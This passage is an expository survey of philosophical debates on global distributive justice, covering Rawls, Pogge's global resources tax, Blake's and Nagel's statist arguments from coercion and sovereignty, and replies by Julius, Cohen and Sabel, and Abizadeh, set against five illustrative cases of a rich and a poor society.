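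This deals with how B's members feel about their own wealth, but not with how A's members treat them. Anderson points out that segregated schools would have been wrong even if no black pupil had felt inferior, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose A's ports have a separate, shabbier entrance for travellers from B. B's members may be content with 100 each, but the entrance still marks them as inferiors. Rawls would surely condemn it, because he gave great weight to mutual respect between peoples and warned against contempt on one side and resentment on the other. But he would object to the insult and not to the gap in wealth. Whether he can separate the two depends on whether large gaps in wealth tend to produce such insults. Pilapil argues that global inequality remains a potential source of humiliation even after the duty of assistance has been fulfilled.

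Rawls relied on an international original position, rather than on reaching the target of the duty of assistance, to address unfair politics. It resembles the one in his earlier book, but its parties represent peoples. Each representative wants to protect their people's independence and its equality with other peoples. They would agree on standards of fair trade and require peoples to correct any unjustified effects that their cooperative organisations have on who gets what. So at least one demand that looks like relational equality continues after the duty of assistance has ended.

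In Rawls's theory, equality holds between peoples, not persons. A decent people may rank its own members and still be the equal of liberal peoples, provided it respects its members' human rights and consults them. A low-ranking member of such a people has equal standing abroad only in the sense that her government does. Relational egalitarians who care about how persons relate would want to know how a foreign merchant treats her, and Rawls's theory covers little of this beyond what human rights require.

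### Pogge's global original position

Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, thought that Rawls should have begun with persons throughout. In *Realizing Rawls* (1989) he proposed a single global original position, whose parties would consider how to arrange the world's institutions as a whole, guided by the interests of individuals. He returned to the subject after Rawls's lecture, in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994), and pointed out that being born in Kansas rather than Iowa makes almost no difference to people's prospects, while being born in Mexico rather than the United States makes a very large one. He considered this accident of birth no less arbitrary than a person's sex, skin colour or parents' wealth.

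Pogge took three egalitarian demands from Rawls's domestic theory and applied them to the world. People with similar motivation and ability should have roughly equal chances to influence the political decisions that shape their lives, including decisions that cross borders. They should also have roughly equal chances of a good education and a good position. Finally, the difference principle should govern the world's institutions. Pogge considered all three demands valid in a world with significant political and economic interdependence, so Barry and Valentini place him among those who think justice depends on institutions or relations. In *Realizing Rawls* he had looked for social cooperation in any "comprehensive and reasonably self-contained system of social interaction". The world economy may well be such a system, but A and B in case 1 plainly do not form one.

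Pogge is also a cosmopolitan in a broader sense, which does not settle how much equality people owe one another. Pinheiro (2020), in *Relational Foundations for Global Egalitarianism and Cosmopolitan Inclusion*, reports the standard definition, which comes from Pogge. Persons are the ultimate units of moral concern, every person counts equally as such a unit, and everyone must treat them as such. Pinheiro notes that David Miller, a defender of national loyalties, called the equal moral worth of all human beings a platitude. Statists can also accept this equal worth, so Pogge's theory justifies equal shares mainly by appeal to the world's institutions.

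### The resources tax of 1994

In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge tried to show that Rawls should, on his own terms, accept some limit on inequality between peoples. For the sake of argument he granted that peoples, not persons, should have representatives at the international stage, that borders divide the world neatly into peoples and that past crimes had no part in drawing them. He then proposed a global resources tax, under which each people would own and control the resources in its territory but pay tax on whatever it extracted. The Saudis could leave their oil in the ground and pay nothing. Pogge suggested extending the tax to pollution and some uses of land. He compared humanity's claim on resources to a minority holding of shares, which gives its owners part of the profits but no say in running the company.

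Pogge proposed raising up to 1 per cent of the world's product, then about $270 billion a year. A tax of $2 a barrel on crude oil would have raised about a sixth of that sum and added about 5 cents to the price of a gallon of petrol. The money would go to the poorest peoples, according to their income and population, so that their members could meet their basic needs with dignity and defend their interests against compatriots and foreigners. Countries that refused to pay would face duties on their trade, which other countries could impose without a world government.

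Rawls assumed that a people cares only about the justice of its own institutions. In one of his arguments for the tax, Pogge replied that if a people also cares even slightly about its members' standard of living, its representative will support the tax. Not knowing whether her people is rich or poor, she will reason that gaining a unit of income matters more to a poor people than losing one does to a rich people. Pogge also thought that Rawls's assumption conflicted with Rawls's own domestic theory, in which just institutions matter for the sake of the individuals who live under them.

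Pogge's other argument grants the assumption. Large inequalities make just institutions hard to maintain in poor countries, because rich outsiders can corrupt them. He mentioned foreign governments that pay for election campaigns or back coups, and companies that bribe politicians to accept hazardous waste. Pogge thought it unrealistic to expect such corruption to stop while income differences remained enormous. Here the distribution matters because of the power it gives some people over others, so a relational egalitarian can use the argument without valuing equal incomes. The argument is good against the differences Pogge described, but probably weaker against an income ratio of two to one between well-ordered societies.

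The tax would not have made the world equal. If the figures for A and B were yearly incomes and A paid B the full 1 per cent of their joint product, each member of A would give up 3, leaving 197 in A and 103 in B. Pogge thought that even a small tax might be enough over the long run. Present inequalities had come from centuries in which the rich used their advantages to gain more, and a modest yearly transfer might prevent this from happening again. He did not present the tax as full justice, but almost any egalitarian would approve of it as a step, and Rawls's theory permits it without requiring it.

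Pogge answered in advance the complaint that the tax takes from responsible peoples what is theirs. He argued that no arrangement of the world economy is the natural baseline, and that rules giving each people unlimited ownership of its resources are as demanding on poor peoples as the tax is on rich ones. Rawls had made the same reply to libertarian critics of the difference principle. The reply weakens Rawls's example of the industrialising country, which assumes that the country is entitled to everything it earned under the existing rules. It doesn't refute the idea that people who save more may fairly end up with more, but rules that tax savings can also respect that idea.

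### Harm instead of equality

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls asked whether egalitarian principles like Pogge's had a target. He argued that principles without one had the consequences he had rejected in his two examples, but that principles with one might be "much the same" as the duty of assistance, apart from practical matters of taxation and administration. He noted that, according to Pogge, the newest version of Pogge's view had both a target and a cut-off point.

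By then Pogge was putting more weight on a different argument. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) he used "explanatory nationalism" for the belief that the causes of severe poverty lie within poor countries. Rawls's account of political culture is a clear example. Pogge agreed that bad government keeps countries poor, but asked why there is so much of it. Part of his answer was that other countries let whoever holds power in a country, however they got it, sell its resources and borrow in its name. This rewards coups and pays for the armies that keep dictators in office. Pogge objected to treating the problem as one of "assisting" the poor because he thought rich countries contribute to poverty as well as failing to relieve it.

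Pogge (2000), in *The international significance of human rights*, argues that people must not cooperate in imposing the present global order if feasible reforms would significantly improve the realisation of human rights. This is a negative duty, a duty not to do harm, which libertarians accept even though they reject duties to share. Pierik, in *Do We Have a Negative Duty Towards the Global Poor?*, quotes Pogge's charge that the better-off are "active participants in the largest, though not the gravest, crime against humanity ever committed", which Pogge put at 18 million deaths a year. On this view, those who take part must reduce the harm and compensate for it.

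In a reply to the philosopher Mathias Risse, Pogge explained that he identifies harm by comparing the position of the poor with what anyone's position would be if the global order were just. If he compared it with their past position instead, a rich country could point to rising incomes to deny harming them. His comparison requires a standard of justice, and to win wide agreement he chose a minimal one, under which an order must fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible.

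With this standard, the argument condemns severe poverty that a better order would avoid, but not inequality. Suppose A and B live under the common body of case 4 and its rules leave B's members with 100, which is enough to meet their human rights. The rules do not harm them in Pogge's sense, even if different rules would give everyone 150. If a global difference principle replaced the minimal standard, the rules would harm B's members as long as some feasible order left the world's worst off with more. But the demand for equality would then come entirely from the difference principle. The claim of harm would explain only why the demand is so urgent and why it falls on those who uphold the rules.

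The argument also doesn't apply where there is no common order, because A's members can't be taking part in imposing rules on B if no rules bind both. The duty therefore forbids nothing in cases 1 and 2, unless respect for each other's coasts already counts as a shared rule about territory. Leaving a common order would also seem to satisfy the duty. If the common body had kept many of B's members in severe poverty, A would owe compensation for the past, but after withdrawing, A would no longer be imposing anything on B.

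In *Global Egalitarianism as a Practice-Independent Ideal*, Reglitz (2011) raises the related difficulty that any theory tying justice to existing practices cannot do justice to people whom a practice affects but does not include. Suppose A forms a trading union with a third society, C, whose members used to buy B's cloth and now buy A's. B is outside the union, yet it may lose most of its income because of the union's rules. Pogge could widen his account of who is subject to an order, but it would then depend more on the effects that societies have on one another and less on the institutions they share.

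### Verdicts on the five cases

The table shows whether each position gives someone grounds to object to the gap between 200 and 100, assuming that both societies are well-ordered.

| | 1. Unaware | 2. Aware but apart | 3. Trade | 4. Common rules | 5. A could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telic egalitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deontic egalitarian | No | Only if leaving the gap alone is a wrong | Perhaps, as to the gains from trade | Probably | As in case 2 |
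| Rawls in 1999 | No | No | Only if the terms are unfair | Only if the rules have unjustified effects | No |
| Pogge's egalitarian view | No | Perhaps, as to natural resources | Only if trade makes them significantly interdependent | Yes | As in case 2 |
| Pogge's harm argument | No | No | No | No, since B has enough | No |

Pogge's egalitarian view may apply in case 2 because he also defended the resources tax as compensation for people excluded from resources that others take. That defence requires only that some people take resources and exclude others from them, so it does not depend on trade.

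The verdicts for Rawls and for Pogge's harm argument would change if B were destitute, with 20 for each member, and too poor to sustain decent institutions. Pogge's harm argument would then apply in case 4, provided better rules could have prevented the poverty, and perhaps in case 3 if the terms of trade had caused it. Rawls's duty of assistance would apply in every case except the first, because it falls on well-ordered peoples whether or not they share institutions with the people who need help. This duty, which Pogge criticised as too weak, can therefore apply between societies that keep apart, where his own harm argument does not.

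Case 5 is difficult for Rawls in a different way. He wanted peoples to stand in "a relation of fair equality", and his principles forbid A to intervene in B or to make war except in self-defence. He also thought that liberal and decent peoples do not want to conquer anyone, and that constitutional democracies do not fight one another. If he was right, B's members have little to fear from A while it remains well-ordered, but whether it does is up to A's members, and B's members have no say.

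## 2001 to 2005: Blake and Nagel on why equality stops at the border

Rawls had stopped short of global equality by making peoples rather than persons the parties to international justice. In the early 2000s the philosophers Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel started from persons but still defended statism. They granted that everyone has the same moral worth, but argued that this requires equality only among people who live under one government. Both based their arguments on what a government does to those people, but the two arguments have different implications for tyrants and colonies.

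### Blake on coercion and autonomy

A statist could say that people may favour their compatriots just as they may favour their friends. Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, did not say this. He looked for a principle that treats all persons impartially and yet has different implications inside and outside a state, much as a doctor who cares equally about her patients will prescribe them different drugs. His principle concerns autonomy, in a sense he took from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An autonomous person shapes her own life by choosing among adequate options, free from coercion and manipulation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

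1. Every person, in whatever country, is entitled to the conditions of an autonomous life.
2. Those conditions include an adequate range of options, which a person can have however rich other people are.
3. Coercion infringes autonomy, even when its victim still has plenty of good options.
4. Coercion therefore needs a justification that each person under it could accept.
5. States constantly coerce their members, through private law and taxation as well as through criminal law.
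6. Private law and taxation largely settle who has what, so a state has to justify people's relative shares to them, including those who have least.
7. Members of different states do not live under a common system of private law and taxation.
8. Relative shares therefore matter among members of one state, while between members of different states it matters only that everyone has enough to be autonomous.

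To see why the third step is plausible, suppose an armed man closes one of the fifty roads out of a village to a woman who never meant to use it. She still has an adequate range of options, but he has made a decision that was hers to make.

A state coerces all its members, and it can't simply stop. Without enforced law, people would live at the mercy of whoever was strongest and would have much less autonomy. Blake therefore asked what could justify the coercion rather than proposing to abolish it. Actual consent can't justify it, because most people are born into their state and cannot easily leave. He appealed instead to hypothetical consent, meaning terms that no one could reasonably reject.

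A state can justify a law against assault without mentioning anyone's income, since the law protects the autonomy even of the people it restrains. Private law, which defines property, inheritance, contract and debt, is harder to justify this way. Bailiffs enforce it, even though it looks like a framework for voluntary dealings. Many different sets of private law rules would protect autonomy about equally well, and they differ mainly in who ends up with what.

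In one of the three economies that earlier illustrated Rawls's difference principle, half the people have 300 and half have 110. In another, half have 200 and half have 120. Someone with 110 can ask why the state enforces rules that leave her with less than she could have had. Telling her that she has enough doesn't answer her question, because she would have had enough under the other rules too. Someone with 120 has no such complaint if no feasible rules would have given the worst off more. Blake thought this kind of reasoning leads to a principle much like Rawls's.

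One could object that her complaint is not about relative shares, since she wants 120 and may not care whether anyone else has 200 or 300. But the state can usually give her more only by giving someone else less, so to answer her it must defend the whole distribution. A state that doesn't govern her has imposed no distribution on her and owes her no such defence.

### Borduria and Syldavia

Blake tested this conclusion with a story about two societies, Borduria and Syldavia, divided by a mountain. Each runs its own affairs with no connection to the other, and one is richer, though people in both have enough to lead autonomous lives. Eventually they discover each other. Blake thought people in the poorer society would still have no valid complaint about having less, because they have only learned about their neighbours, who have imposed nothing on them.

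The story resembles Parfit's Divided World, except that Blake let his societies meet. He argued that two peoples can have a relation that does not call for equal shares. On his argument, trade would not change this, provided neither side forced the terms on the other. A Syldavian who dislikes the price of Bordurian cheese can refuse to buy it, but she cannot refuse her own country's property law.

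If the Syldavians were starving, Blake's principle would require the Bordurians to help them. Nath later changed the story to ask whether people in two such societies can relate as superiors and inferiors even when everyone has enough.

The story is less effective against Beitz's resource argument. Suppose the richer society owes its wealth to silver on its own side of the mountain. Beitz would ask what entitles its members to keep all the silver, and they can't answer him by pointing out that the two societies have no common government. Blake set aside questions like this, about what division of the earth would be just to begin with. He took existing states as given and asked what they must do to justify themselves to the people they coerce.

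### Nagel on justice and sovereignty

Nagel took up the question in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005; Spanish translation, Nagel 2015). He found it very hard to resist the claim of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes that people can work out true principles of justice by reasoning but can achieve justice only within a sovereign state. Nagel did not accept Hobbes's view that justice rests on self-interest, but he argued that the claim about sovereignty does not depend on it.

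Nagel called his position the political conception of justice and contrasted it with cosmopolitanism. It goes roughly like this:

1. A just economic order exists only if a great many people keep to common rules for a long time, and they can do so only if each is assured that the others will.
2. Among large numbers of people, only a sovereign, with the authority to make rules and a monopoly of force to uphold them, can give that assurance.
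3. People owe everyone respect for basic human rights and help in desperate need. They do not owe everyone equal treatment in other respects.
4. A state's members have not chosen to belong to it, and its rules bind them whether they like it or not.
5. The state makes those rules in its members' name and expects them to accept its authority even when they disagree with its decisions. Each member is therefore both a subject of the rules and, in a sense, one of their authors.
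6. Because each member answers for the rules and has to uphold them, each may ask why she should accept the arbitrary inequalities they produce.
7. No institution makes rules in this way for everyone in the world, so people in different states cannot ask this of one another.

The argument about assurance, in the first two steps, applies even to people of great goodwill. Suppose a thousand farmers all want to share a river fairly, but each suspects that a few of the others will take too much at night. A farmer who restrains himself harms his own crop, and the river may still run dry. However fair-minded he is, he cannot make the sharing fair on his own. Nagel added that a few rebels are enough to wreck such a scheme.

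This doesn't yet establish statism. Nagel pointed out that a cosmopolitan could also accept that global justice requires a global sovereign. The cosmopolitan would regret that the world has none, while someone who holds the political conception would regret only poverty and tyranny. They disagree about why equality matters at all, and Nagel answered that question by appealing to the two roles that each citizen has.

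Nagel began from Rawls's demand that a society justify differences in prospects that come from unchosen facts such as class and talent. Since nobody chooses a country of birth either, he admitted it was somewhat surprising that one arbitrary fact, membership of a state, should decide who may complain about other arbitrary facts. He concluded that Rawls must have been objecting to people being made participants in institutions that produce arbitrary inequality, not to arbitrary inequality as such.

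The Mises Review's *Indifference to the World* (2005), a hostile review of the article, argued instead that Nagel had unintentionally shown that Rawls's whole political philosophy rests on an unfounded premise. It used the golfer Tiger Woods as its example of undeserved talent. This conclusion seems hasty, because some demands for impartiality apply only within particular roles. A judge must not favour her cousin in court, but she may invite him to dinner without inviting the other party. Nagel still needs to explain why being a citizen resembles being a judge.

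Nagel's explanation is that a state makes demands on its members' wills. It holds them responsible for what it does in their name, and it requires their active cooperation, which nobody can legitimately demand without giving reasons. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of teaching notes, reports that neither a student nor the notes' writer could see what responsibility for a society's rules has to do with reducing arbitrary inequality. Perhaps the connection is that people who have to regard a set of rules as their own need a reason to do so, and those whom the rules have put at the bottom through no fault of their own need a better reason than the threat of punishment. This explains why the state owes them a justification, but it doesn't show that only a fairly equal distribution could provide one. Nagel mostly took that claim from Rawls.

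### Immigration and trade

Nagel used immigration law to argue that a large effect on someone's life is not enough to create a demand for equality. A man refused entry to a rich country may lose most of what he could have earned. But the country enforces its law against him without making it in his name or asking him to accept it as his own, so it does not have to give his interests equal weight. It can justify the law to him by showing that the law respects the human rights he has independently of any state.

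A country's freedom to exclude people has limits. In extreme circumstances, turning someone away may violate human rights or the duty to rescue people in need, and Nagel cited the special provisions for political asylum. A state also has a right to be left alone only if it does not harm others.

The Pomona notes describe a foreigner who wants to cross a border, or to sell goods to willing buyers, and who asks why he should accept rules that give citizens this freedom and deny it to him. Nagel answers that nobody asks him to accept them. It is odd that a state should owe someone less because it asks less of him. But the guards will stop him whether or not he accepts the rules, and critics of both Nagel and Blake soon emphasized this.

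Blake acknowledged that states coerce people at their borders, but held that each kind of coercion needs its own justification. A state has to justify its whole system of property and taxation to its members, because it imposes that system on them, whereas all it has to justify to a would-be immigrant is keeping him out.

International trade was a harder case for Nagel, because people in different countries do live under common rules about property, patents, loans and tariffs. He divided the bodies that make or administer such rules into three groups. Some exercise powers that states have handed over by treaty. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, for instance, courts in the United States, Canada and Mexico had to enforce the decisions of the treaty's bodies. Others, such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, belong to the states that fund them. The rest are informal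 networks of officials, such as the Basel Committee, through which thirteen central banks then coordinated bank supervision.

According to Nagel, all these bodies act for states or parts of states. Each government answers to its own citizens, and none of the bodies answers to all the individuals its rules affect. He thought this was true even where states have strong reasons to join and would lose heavily by leaving. A contract between two firms in one country may belong to a just economic system, because taxes and other laws correct its effects, but contracts between sovereign states, which he compared to the contracts libertarians favour, have no such background.

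Nagel also considered the objection that common membership comes in degrees. An American has a weaker institutional tie to the person in the Philippines who assembles his computer than to the New Yorker who irons his shirt, so perhaps he owes the Filipino worker a weaker form of the equality he owes the New Yorker. Nagel granted that such a theory might be possible, but doubted that trade rules create even a weaker demand for equality. He thought a sliding scale less plausible than either a single standard for everyone or a sharp difference between fellow citizens and foreigners. If international bodies don't act in the name of the individuals they affect, he saw no reason for those individuals to have even a small claim to equal treatment.

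This part of the argument relies heavily on the phrase "in the name of". A trade rule that closes a factory affects its workers in the same way whether two governments agreed on it or a world parliament passed it. For Nagel, the difference is that a parliament would claim to speak for the workers and expect their allegiance, while the two governments claim only to have made a bargain.

### Whether coercion is enough

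Nagel noted that Blake had reached similar conclusions from a quite different starting point. For Blake, equality depends on the coercion a state exercises through its law. Nagel also requires that the people under the law share responsibility for it in some way. In *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, a critique of Nagel, Mráz (2010) states Nagel's view as two conditions. A political authority must exercise coercion, and it must be possible to attribute the effects to the people it coerces.

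The difference matters a great deal in a tyranny but hardly at all in a democracy, where citizens are both the law's subjects and its authors. Blake's argument applies to a tyrant's subjects at least as strongly as to anyone else, since the tyrant coerces them constantly and can't justify it. Nagel's argument seems to weaken their claim. Members of the Pomona class raised this problem, asking whether people under a monarchy or an authoritarian state have a weaker case for equality because they have less responsibility for its rules. The notes call that result perverse.

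Nagel had considered a version of this problem in a footnote. The legal scholar Robert Post had asked him whether subjects of a government imposed from outside, such as a colonial regime or the occupation of Germany and Japan after the Second World War, have a claim to justice. Nagel thought they do, because a colonial government claims to rule with authority, not by force alone. It says its laws serve its subjects and expects them to uphold those laws as participants. On a broad interpretation, it therefore governs in their name, though they had no part in making the laws.

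This avoids the perverse result for most tyrannies, because nearly all tyrants claim to rule for the good of their people. But it makes joint authorship very thin, since the subjects of a colony count as authors of its law only because the governor says so. The problem also remains for a ruler who makes no such claim. Suppose a warlord takes a third of every harvest at gunpoint, announces that he does it because he can, and asks for no one's loyalty. He violates his victims' human rights, but by Nagel's test he seems to owe them socioeconomic equality only once he declares himself their king and protector.

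| Who is using force | Does Blake's argument give those under it a claim to equality? | Does Nagel's? |
|---|---|---|
| A democratic state | Yes | Yes |
| A colonial government that claims authority | Yes | Yes, on his broad interpretation |
| A warlord who claims no authority | Yes, if he controls the economic life of his victims | Apparently not, though he violates their human rights |
| A border guard who turns a migrant away | No, though the state must justify the exclusion | No, provided the exclusion respects his human rights |

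Blake's view gives the more plausible answer about the warlord. A defender of Nagel might reply that we should ask a robber to stop robbing people, not to rob them equally. This is true, but a victim who can't make him stop still has reason to complain if he takes half of her harvest and a tenth of her neighbour's.

### A demand that separation avoids

Blake and Nagel are both relationists, and both defend a conditional form of equality. Nagel wrote that the only universal requirement of equality is to give equal status to anyone with whom we share a strong political community that imposes its rules by force. Nobody is excluded from this in advance, and he thought everyone counts as a moral equal in that sense.

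The condition is much narrower than the earlier one, which required people to treat anyone they deal with as an equal. A's members could trade with B's for centuries without meeting it. Nagel did not think people have any duty to bring it about. He compared the obligations of justice to those that come with marriage and children, which people must honour if they have them but need not seek out. He said people may even try to avoid taking them on.

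Nagel accepted a duty, which he found in both Hobbes and Kant, to leave the state of nature by forming or supporting a state. But people owe this duty to no one in particular, and can meet it by joining with whatever community is ready to live under law with them. On his view, everyone may have a right to live in a just society, but no one has a duty to live in one with everyone else. Once two societies each have a lawful government, they have done all that this duty requires.

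Blake's theory has the same implication for a different reason. Coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it, so a people does nothing wrong by declining to impose its law on its neighbours. If A's members refuse to set up a common body with B because they don't want to share their wealth, Blake can call them ungenerous, but his argument gives B's members no claim to a common body.

Dissolving an existing common body is less simple. Suppose A and B live under the body of case 4. On both theories, B's members can object to the gap its rules leave while it lasts. If its last act is to divide the territory and the treasury, it also enforces that decision on them and, on Nagel's view, makes it in their name. They can therefore demand that it justify the division. On either theory, though, they cannot object to later gaps merely as gaps. If the division was fair and A is twice as rich as B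 fifty years later, A's members owe B's no explanation. Beitz's 1999 theory is harder to satisfy, because it also requires A's members to consider B's members impartially when deciding whether to separate at all.

On Nagel's account, societies that stay separate avoid demands for relational equality as well as for equal shares. He listed democracy, equal citizenship, freedom from discrimination and equality of opportunity among the claims that people have only on their fellow citizens. Nagel could condemn the shabbier entrance for B's travellers at A's ports if it violated their human rights, but he couldn't say that A owes them the equal status it owes its own citizens. A traveller might reply that she has to obey A's laws while she is in the port, but it is unclear from his account whether that makes her enough of a member to be owed equal status.

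### What remains owed to foreigners

Blake and Nagel both rejected indifference to people abroad. Nagel cited figures from Pogge, already some years old in 2005, showing that nearly 20 per cent of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day and more than 45 per cent on less than two dollars, while the average income in rich economies was 75 dollars a day. He thought these facts were so grim that justice might almost be a side issue, since anyone who isn't simply an egoist must accept a duty to help people facing starvation or early death from preventable disease. He also thought rich countries could meet this duty without terrible cost if each did its share.

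Blake's minimum is probably higher than Nagel's. A person can be far from starving and still lack adequate options, for example if she has no schooling and only one possible employer. But both duties apply only to people below a minimum, and B's members are by assumption above both minimums.

Nagel added several other duties. Countries must not support or help to perpetuate grossly unjust regimes. People have a secondary duty to do something, where they can, to protect foreigners from the worst violations of their rights, and he allowed that there might be a similar duty to promote just institutions where they are missing. States should temper self-interest with humanity when they bargain. He thought it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their farmers when this shuts developing countries' products out of the market. B's cloth-makers could use the same argument against a subsidy for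 weavers in A, if B were poor enough for the loss to cause real hardship.

Nagel dropped Rawls's demand that well-ordered peoples respect one another as equals. He thought the limits on what a state may do abroad come from the human rights of individuals, not from any equality between peoples. He still required respect for other societies' self-government, because people engaged in a legitimate common project have a right to carry it on. But if one people treated another as a junior partner without violating anyone's rights, Nagel could not object, as Rawls could, that it had failed to respect the other as an equal.

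### Injustice as the path to justice

Despite its conservative implications, Nagel's article ends with a radical speculation. Rich countries want stronger world institutions to deal with trade, security and the climate, but they fear the obligations that would come with them, and Nagel thought this fear did a good deal to keep such institutions weak. In the history of states, however, power has usually come before legitimacy. Someone concentrates power for his own purposes, and the people he governs later demand a say in how he uses it. Nagel's example was the founding of the United States, which depended on protecting slavery. Lincoln understood that he had to preserve the Union's power over its whole territory before anyone could make that power more just.

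Nagel therefore expected that global justice, if it ever came, would probably come through unjust global institutions. Powerful states would create them to serve their own interests, and the people subject to them would then have something to contest. On his theory, equality matters only under a common authority, so even an unjust authority gives people a claim to equality that they lacked before. The theory also gives a rich society that wants to keep its wealth a reason to prevent such an authority from forming.

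### The five cases again

As before, the table concerns the gap between 200 and 100, and assumes that everyone in B has enough by either philosopher's standard.

| | 1. Unaware | 2. Aware but apart | 3. Trade | 4. Common rules | 5. A could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | No | No | No, unless A forces the terms on B | Yes | No, unless A uses or threatens force |
| Nagel | No | No | No | Yes, if the common body claims authority over individuals | No |

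In case 4, Nagel's answer depends largely on how the common body works. If it legislates for the members of both societies as a government does, they can demand equality from it and, through it, from one another. If two governments agree on the rules by treaty and each enforces them on its own members, he would say that B's members must take their complaint to B's government. Blake would look at what the rules do. If they settle property and taxes for everyone, and bailiffs enforce them, an arrangement between two governments may affect a weaver in B much as a single government would.

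In case 5, Blake's and Nagel's theories give almost no grounds for objecting to A's power so long as A doesn't use it. Blake objects to coercion, and A coerces nobody by keeping a fleet in port. He could object if A threatened to seize B's harbour unless B lowered its tariffs, because a threat is coercive even if no ship sails. But B's government may lower the tariffs without any such threat, because it can see the fleet from the harbour wall.

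## 2006 to 2011: replies to Blake and Nagel, from border coercion to reciprocity

On Blake's and Nagel's accounts, a rich society can avoid demands for equality simply by not sharing a government with a poorer one. As Barry and Valentini point out, anyone who defends equality at home but rejects it abroad has to identify what makes equality apply and show that it is missing between states. *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, which had published Blake's and Nagel's articles, printed four replies in 2006 and 2007. In one, Andrea Sangiovanni agreed that equality stops at the border but thought that Blake and Nagel had given the wrong reason.

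### Julius on rulers who claim no authority

In "Nagel's Atlas" (2006), the philosopher A. J. Julius attacked Nagel's premise that a government owes equality only to people in whose name it makes its rules. The premise exempts any ruler who claims no authority, such as a warlord who robs farmers at gunpoint. Harry (2005), in a blog post recommending a draft of the paper, reported that Julius shares Nagel's foundational assumptions but concludes that the boundaries of justice are global.

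Nagel had foreseen part of the problem and answered that even colonial governments claim to serve their subjects. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, argued that no reading could rescue Nagel's premise that justice applies only where rulers act in their subjects' name. If every ruler who uses force counts as doing so, the premise adds nothing to the requirement of coercion. If some don't count, they will be the ones who make no attempt to justify themselves, so the nearer a tyranny comes to slavery, the less anyone could criticise it as unjust.

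The best defence of the premise appeals to responsibility. Nagel only hinted at it, but Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, worked it out in detail before rejecting Nagel's conclusion:

1. An inequality is unjust only if some agent is responsible for it.
2. Many inequalities result from countless acts of buying, hiring and saving, each of them permissible, so no individual is responsible for the outcome.
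3. Someone is responsible for such an outcome only if the people who produce it together form a collective agent.
4. They form a collective agent only if they have a central procedure for making decisions and the power to enforce them.
5. Inequalities of this kind can therefore be unjust only among people who share such a procedure.

The fourth step draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit. Suppose three councillors vote on whether a bridge is unsafe, whether the town can afford repairs, and whether to repair it. Each supports repairing it if and only if it is unsafe and the town can afford the work. The first says yes to everything. The second thinks the bridge is unsafe but the repairs are too expensive. The third thinks the repairs are affordable but the bridge is safe. Each councillor is consistent, yet the majority votes that the bridge is unsafe, that the town can afford repairs, and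 that the council should not repair it. To act consistently, the council needs a procedure that sometimes overrides the majority on a question. The decisions then belong to the council itself, and it is responsible for them.

This may explain why nobody has to answer for inequalities that arise in a market no one runs. But it doesn't help Nagel with the warlord, who decides how much each farmer loses. The warlord is clearly responsible, and the farmers can complain of unequal treatment whether or not he speaks in their name. Miklosi also argues that Nagel's own account of authority would apply standards of justice to the system of states as a whole, because states' claims to authority cannot be assessed separately.

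### Cohen and Sabel on inclusion

Nagel doubted that international bodies create even a weak demand for equal treatment. Cohen and Sabel's *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?", 2006) distinguished weak from strong statism. Weak statism holds that full distributive equality applies only within a state. Strong statism adds that nothing more demanding than humanitarian duty applies anywhere else. Even if full equality comes from joint authorship, as Nagel argued, lesser demands could have other sources, so his argument supports only weak statism.

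Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel called these lesser demands inclusion. Rule-makers must give some weight to the reasonable concerns of the people who live under their rules, hear their objections and answer for the result, but they need not give everyone equal shares. Cohen and Sabel thought these demands already apply to bodies like the World Trade Organization, because a country cannot choose which of the organization's rules to accept, and staying out is too damaging to be a real option.

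Suppose a body that regulates trade between A and B is considering a new standard for cloth, under which each member of A would gain 1 and each member of B would lose 10. If B's members can still live decently on 90, humanitarian duty doesn't forbid the standard. Inclusion forbids it unless the body can give B's members a serious reason for a loss so much larger than the gain. Inclusion would not require the body to bring everyone to 150.

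Nagel would answer that the members of B should complain to their own government, which agreed to join the body. He would also object that "some weight" is vague. But B's government may have agreed because it would otherwise have lost its main market, and Nagel accepted a duty to temper self-interest with humanity in bargaining, which is no more precise. Relational egalitarians have a further reason to take inclusion seriously, because Anderson defined equals partly as people who justify their actions to one another and take consultation for granted. A body that consults B's weavers and gives them reasons satisfies part of this definition, although the weavers remain half as rich as their customers.

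### Abizadeh on two ways of needing a government

Nagel's farmers could not share their river fairly without a sovereign to enforce the sharing. Abizadeh argues that a need like this doesn't show who has claims of justice. He distinguishes between an institution that must exist before any demand of justice arises (an existence condition) and one that people need in order to fully satisfy the demand (an instrumental condition).

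A loan is an existence condition of a borrower's duty to repay, because without it he would owe nothing. If his creditor lives on an island, a ferry may be an instrumental condition of repaying, but without the ferry he still owes the money and has to find another way to send it. According to Abizadeh, statists often treat a shared basic structure as an existence condition of justice, when Rawls's main argument shows only that it is an instrumental one.

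According to that argument, even if every bargain is fair, the results can accumulate over decades until some people are too weak to bargain on fair terms. Nobody intends this, and no rule for individual buyers and sellers could prevent it without being impossibly burdensome. Institutions such as the tax system therefore have to correct the results. Abizadeh infers that where people trade without such institutions, they ought to create them. If a fully just global structure is out of reach, they should use second-best means, because the ideal still applies when people can achieve only part of it.

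Samuel Freeman, a defender of Rawls's position, holds that distributive justice divides the benefits of cooperation and that cooperation presupposes political institutions, which the world as a whole lacks. But in Rawls's sense, cooperation already includes fair terms. Abizadeh objects that Freeman therefore treats fair terms, which are part of what justice demands, as a condition for those demands to apply, so that people whose dealings are unfair would have no claim to fair ones.

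This is a good reply to Freeman, but only a partial one to Blake and Nagel. The farmers' need for a sovereign does look like the need for a ferry. Blake, however, claims that coercion creates the demand for a justification, and Nagel says the same of coercion exercised in people's name. Abizadeh accepts that on a theory like Blake's, coercive institutions are an existence condition. He objects that states coerce outsiders too.

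### Abizadeh on borders

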